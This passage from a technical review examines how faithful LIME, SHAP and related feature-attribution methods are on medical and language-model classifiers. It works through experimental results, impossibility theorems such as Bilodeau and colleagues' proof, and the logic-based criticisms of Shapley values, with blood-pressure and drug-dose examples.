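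LIME's score on the trial reports is tiny, and on five of the six general data sets it is at least 30 times higher. The medical subject is unlikely to be the main reason, because LIME also scored close to zero on the sixth set, Wikipedia articles that have nothing to do with medicine. The trial reports and the Wikipedia articles were too long for BERT, the language model used on the other five sets, so DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler network for both.

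That simpler network did badly at both tasks, which limits how far its confidence can fall. If a network gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.45 and would, with no information, give each of three answers 0.33, even a perfect explanation can lower that probability by only about 0.12.

The network's weakness doesn't fully explain LIME's low score, because gradients scored almost eight times as high on the same trial reports. LIME had to estimate thousands of attributions from a sample of perturbations, whereas one pass gives the gradient for every token. On the six general data sets, LIME did better than gradients.

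A second test kept only the top tokens. On the trial reports, the network's confidence rose by an average of 0.128 when it was given only LIME's top tokens. A fragment of an article shouldn't be better evidence than the whole article, so the network may have been responding to how unusual the shortened text was.

The trial reports also show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Attention weights, which the network itself uses to combine words, matched the human markings far better than LIME did. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the markings, while LIME scored 0.014, the same as a random order. Yet removing the words with the most attention barely changed the network's confidence (−0.002), so an attention map that would have looked right to a doctor showed little about what drove the answer.

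### SHAP on a classifier of medical studies

Zhou and colleagues ran a more recent test on BioLinkBERT, a language model for biomedical text that they had trained to judge whether a study's methods were rigorous. They chose 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample included many difficult cases. The model classified 70.5% of them correctly, compared with 87.9% of its full validation set.

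The researchers masked tokens in order of attribution, treating tokens that counted towards rigour separately from those that counted against it. SHAP's partition explainer scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, where a higher score means a larger change in the expected direction. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Integrated gradients doesn't mask tokens to compute its attributions, so its similar score can't be due to the method resembling the test.

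But the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.367 across 80,901 tokens. SHAP was better at finding tokens that counted against rigour, while integrated gradients was better at finding those that counted towards it.

The paper also tested GPT-4o, a general language model, as the explainer. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received BioLinkBERT's scores and produced attributions. Its attributions scored only 0.025 to 0.029, although it tried more perturbations than SHAP, and it cost about a dollar per study. This test does not show how well SHAP would explain GPT-4o itself.

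### Tests on generative models

Kang and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on a model that writes answers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters. The model answered general questions, and the features were the words or sentences of the passages it had to read. The researchers also tested a small classifier on film reviews. For each input, they masked random features 10,000 times and measured how much of the variation in the output the explanation could predict:

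$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

Here f̂ is the output the explanation implies and f̄ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1. In the "no pneumonia" example, SHAP scores 0.33. No explanation with one number per word can score above 0.67, because it can't represent the interaction between the words. LIME reaches that limit with a very wide kernel.

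Kang and colleagues' own method, SPEX, also scores combinations of words. On long inputs, it improved on methods that score features separately, such as LIME and SHAP, by up to 20%. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and uses masks designed to find them without testing every combination. With the paper's settings, an input of 1,000 features still takes tens of thousands of queries. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a later version, ProxySPEX, is about as faithful with a tenth of the queries.

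This test uses random masks that hide half the input on average, so it shows whether an explanation predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. A doctor is more likely to want to know how the model's output would change if one fact in the note were different.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME to larger models, including GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The method, gSMILE, changes the prompt, measures how much the distribution of answers shifts, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The stability test covered ten prompts, but the comparisons of fidelity and consistency between models used only one, "What is the meaning of life?" Those six words have 64 subsets, so the 60 perturbations in the thesis's timing test could cover nearly all of them. Such coverage is impossible for a 2,000-token clinical note, so the comparisons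 give little evidence of how well gSMILE would work on one.

Wording that carries no facts can also change a model's output. Shilpika and colleagues examined eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven general prompts. A small Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a space probe when the text in the prompt was labelled "Passage", but a coherent one when the label was changed to "Sentence". The headings in a hospital's note template could influence a model in the same way, and a faithful explanation would then have to highlight them.

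A limited search found no test of LIME or SHAP on a generative model answering questions about clinical notes, and none on the leading language models of 2026. The newest models tested by Kang and colleagues and by Dehghani date from 2024.

### From small classifiers to current models

Some of the difficulties remain however large the model is. A 2,000-token note has the same number of subsets for any model, and each query takes more compute with a larger one. A single score per word also doesn't show how a model combines words such as "no" and "pneumonia".

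The scores don't carry over. Karthiga and colleagues' network reads at most 128 tokens, about 6% of such a note, and chooses between two labels. A larger model may also guess a masked word from its context, so removing the word changes the output little even though the model uses the word when it is present. LIME and SHAP could then score worse or better on the same test for reasons that experiments on small classifiers don't show.

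Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a note mentions warfarin, and the model writes "the patient takes warfarin" and then advises against aspirin. If a researcher masks "warfarin" in the note but keeps the model's original steps, the advice remains likely because the model can still read the drug's name in those steps. An attribution for the advice alone would therefore assign little importance to "warfarin" in the note, even though the model got the fact from there. Regenerating the steps after each masking would avoid this, but it takes longer and adds random variation between answers.

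A hospital could test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one fact in a note, such as the drug or an allergy, and running the model again. If the advice changes, a faithful explanation of the original answer should give that fact substantial weight.

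## A mathematical limit that holds for any data

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP values can't reliably answer some basic questions about a network, even when the software calculates them exactly. Unlike experiments, which test LIME and SHAP on particular networks and records, the proof applies to every data set that meets its conditions.

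### Two networks with the same attribution

Suppose two networks predict a patient's risk from systolic blood pressure alone. The reference pressure is 120, and the patient's is 160.

| Blood pressure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 160 (patient) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 170 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| SHAP attribution | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With only one feature, SHAP must assign it the whole difference between the patient's score and the reference score, which is 0.6 for both networks. But at 160, increasing the feature raises network A's score and lowers network B's. A doctor who reads the 0.6 as "raising this value raises the risk" would therefore be wrong about network B. More sampling wouldn't help, because 0.6 is the exact Shapley value in both cases.

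### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the background data. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which researchers usually present as strengths.

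Together, these properties let someone change a network near the patient without changing the explanation. In the example, network B equals network A plus this function of the blood pressure x:

$$w(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,x-120)}{120} - \frac{\max(0,\,x-150)}{30}$$

The function w is 0 at both 120 and 160, so SHAP gives it an attribution of 0. By linearity, adding w to network A leaves the attribution at 0.6. The same construction works on a network with many features. Since w uses only blood pressure, marginal SHAP also gives it zero attribution for every other feature, and none of the network's attributions change. If the background contains many patients, w also has to average zero over them. A few more bends in w can achieve this, as long as some of those patients have pressures well away from 160.

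The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include such changes. Linear regression is not rich enough, because two points on a straight line fix its slope. A neural network can add w with two ReLU units, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The condition does not depend on whether the feature is a blood pressure or a bank balance.

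### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that the network's score rises with blood pressure near the patient's value, and the other that it falls. A test is any rule for choosing between the two based on the attributions.

Suppose a rule outputs "rising" with probability p when the attribution is 0.6. It is right about network A with probability p and about network B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so tossing a weighted coin without looking at the explanation can do equally well.

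In the theorem, sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks for which one hypothesis is true, and specificity is the same for the other hypothesis. For a complete and linear method, under the conditions above,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

These are worst cases over possible networks, whereas the sensitivity of a medical test is an average over patients. A rule could therefore be right about most networks that hospitals use and still be no better than guessing in the worst case.

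### Spurious features and advice to patients

An auditor may want to know whether a network depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a hospital tag or an ID number. An attribution, whether large or zero, does not show whether the network responds to changes in a feature near the patient's value. A third network could reach 0.8 at a pressure of 140 and stay at 0.8 for higher pressures. The attribution would again be 0.6, although moderate changes around 160 would have no effect. A fourth could return 0.2 at 120, 0.5 at 150 and 0.2 at 160. Its attribution would be zero, although lowering this patient's pressure by 10 would more than double the score.

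The theorem is consistent with the radiograph experiment, in which SHAP was extremely good at finding an artificial tag. The experiment showed that SHAP can find a shortcut in particular networks, but the theorem means there is no guarantee that it will in every network.

Attributions are also a risky basis for advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse. Networks A and B have the same explanation, but lowering the pressure from 160 to 150 reduces A's score by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.10, so the same advice improves one score and worsens the other. Even when the advice improves the score, it may not improve the patient's health.

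*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, also describes experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them medical. The experiments compared attribution methods, including LIME, with evaluating the model repeatedly, and this simple approach could outperform many of the more complex methods. The researchers plotted correct detections against false alarms but gave no summary number for each curve, so it is hard to tell how far SHAP fell short.

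### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that in a simple class of models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That figure depends on the class of models, so it can't be used as an error rate for hospital networks.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete and linear, as stated in the preprint's appendix. In the example, LIME can distinguish the networks if it uses blood pressure without binning it and keeps its perturbations close to the patient's values. A line fitted to network B at 150, 160 and 170 falls by 0.01 per unit of pressure. But if LIME adds the point at 120 and weights all four equally, the line rises by about 0.011 per unit, which is the wrong direction for this patient.

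The limit applies to marginal SHAP but not to conditional SHAP. When features depend on each other, conditional SHAP can give some of the credit for w to features correlated with blood pressure, so adding w can change the explanation. This doesn't make conditional SHAP reliable, because with a single feature the two versions are identical and both give 0.6 for networks A and B.

Restricting the network can also help. If a developer builds it so that the score can never fall as blood pressure rises, network B is impossible. With an attribution of 0.6, the score then cannot be falling at the patient's value, although it could be flat there.

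### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To learn whether lowering this patient's pressure by 10 would lower the score, a hospital can run the network at 150 and compare the result with the score at 160, without needing an attribution.

A few queries can miss changes in the score between them, so a claim about a whole range needs a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score changes by at most 0.02 per unit of pressure between 150 and 170, querying all 21 whole numbers in that range gives the score at any point to within 0.01.

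The number of evaluations needed rises quickly when the question involves changing several features together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. If each extra feature doubled it, 20 features would need about 20 million. For ten features, though, querying takes fewer evaluations than Kernel SHAP, which needs about 30,000 to evaluate all 1,024 subsets with 30 background records.

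Like LIME and SHAP, direct queries can test the model on a patient who couldn't exist, because they change one value and keep the rest. But the person making the query can choose realistic changes.

### Replies and later proofs

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that the theorem concerns a SHAP value at a single point. Calculating SHAP values across a feature's whole range shows how the attribution changes with the feature, which a single value cannot show. At pressures of 150, 160 and 170, network A's attributions rise from 0.45 to 0.60 to 0.75, while network B's fall from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.50.

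This works in the example because the network has only one feature. With more features, interactions can make the curve misleading. Suppose a network's score is 0.5 − 0.2a + 0.3ab, where a is the dose of a drug from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the patient has kidney disease and 0 otherwise. The reference is a patient who takes none of the drug and doesn't have kidney disease.

| Dose, for a patient with kidney disease | Network's score | SHAP attribution for the dose |
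|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The score rises with the dose while the dose's attribution falls, because SHAP assigns half of the harmful interaction to kidney disease. Adding both features' attributions at each dose would recover the right direction, but by completeness that sum is the network's score minus a constant, so the researcher could have found the direction from the network without SHAP.

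Enouen and Liu regard interactions as SHAP's real limitation. They prove that SHAP curves are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data and seeing whether it matches the network's accuracy. On a data set of forest types, the additive model was 72.4% accurate and the network 80.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 33.2% and 65.0%. Gaps like these suggest that the network relies on interactions. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two equally accurate models can use the features differently. Enouen and Liu also suggest a better test, which is to check whether the additive model reproduces the network's own predictions.

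Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models in a class that give the patient the same prediction, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when the slopes and curvature are small.

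Günther and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that explanations of complex black boxes provide no tangible information. Even their own definitions allow an explanation to rule out some models without being informative. In the blood pressure example, an attribution of 0.6 rules out every network that gives the same score at 120 and 160. Their proof for SHAP also concerns trees, and their analysis of gradients uses the exact slope at one point, whereas LIME samples a neighbourhood. Developers could still act on these results by publishing limits on how sharply a network's output can change, or by reporting explanations that hold for a whole region around the patient.

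A separate proof in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) does cover LIME. It shows that, in general, no single attribution method can both point to useful changes and remain stable when the input changes slightly. The paper gives counterexamples for LIME and SHAP. The conflict arises even with one feature. Suppose a network flags patients whose laboratory value lies between 4 and 6, and a patient can change the value by at most 1.5. A patient at 4.1 can avoid the flag only by lowering the value, and one at 5.9 only by raising it. Between these values, the attribution must either jump from one sign to the other or pass through zero. A jump makes it unstable, and a zero gives no direction to a patient who could leave the range either way. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions for one patient, which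 could present both options.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, extends the argument to rankings of collinear features. If two equally good models rank radius and perimeter in opposite orders, one fixed ranking can't be faithful to both, and a ranking that changes with the model isn't stable. Reporting the two features as tied avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms the logic, but experiments are still needed to show whether a hospital's models disagree in this way.

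### The logic-based criticism of SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, construct classifiers for which exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, note that earlier critics of SHAP had mostly examined tools that approximate Shapley values. The new objection applies to the exact values, so better approximation would not answer it.

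*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. All four combinations are equally likely, and both features are 1 in the input to be explained.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 equals 1, the output is always 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 isn't. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 and feature 2 an attribution of 0.25. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 (+0.25), but fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1 (−0.25), and SHAP averages the two changes. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases with continuous models, whose outputs can't change abruptly, so the problem isn't confined to small tables of whole numbers.

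One objection is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features, while relevance identifies which features keep the output from changing. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection because it finds no meaning for the SHAP values that wouldn't mislead a decision-maker. It also cites an earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of 0.

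That justification holds if "no influence" means that a feature never changes the model's output. Feature 2 does change the output when feature 1 is 0, so its attribution of 0.25 doesn't break any Shapley rule. But the criticism is valid against the common reading of a zero SHAP value as meaning that the feature didn't matter to this prediction. A doctor who read the example that way would dismiss the one feature that guaranteed the result.

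The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S), the value of knowing a set of features. v(S) becomes 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. A tool called nuSHAP estimates these scores, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest ranks. The average agreement was 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers, 0.20 on SPECTF (a table of measurements from heart scans), and 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, though this fits the digit result better than the iris result. The tools define importance differently, so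 low agreement is to be expected and can't show which ranking is more useful to a doctor. The logical definition also has a practical drawback. When nuSHAP checks a guarantee over every possible input, a combination of values that no real patient could have can be enough to make a feature relevant.
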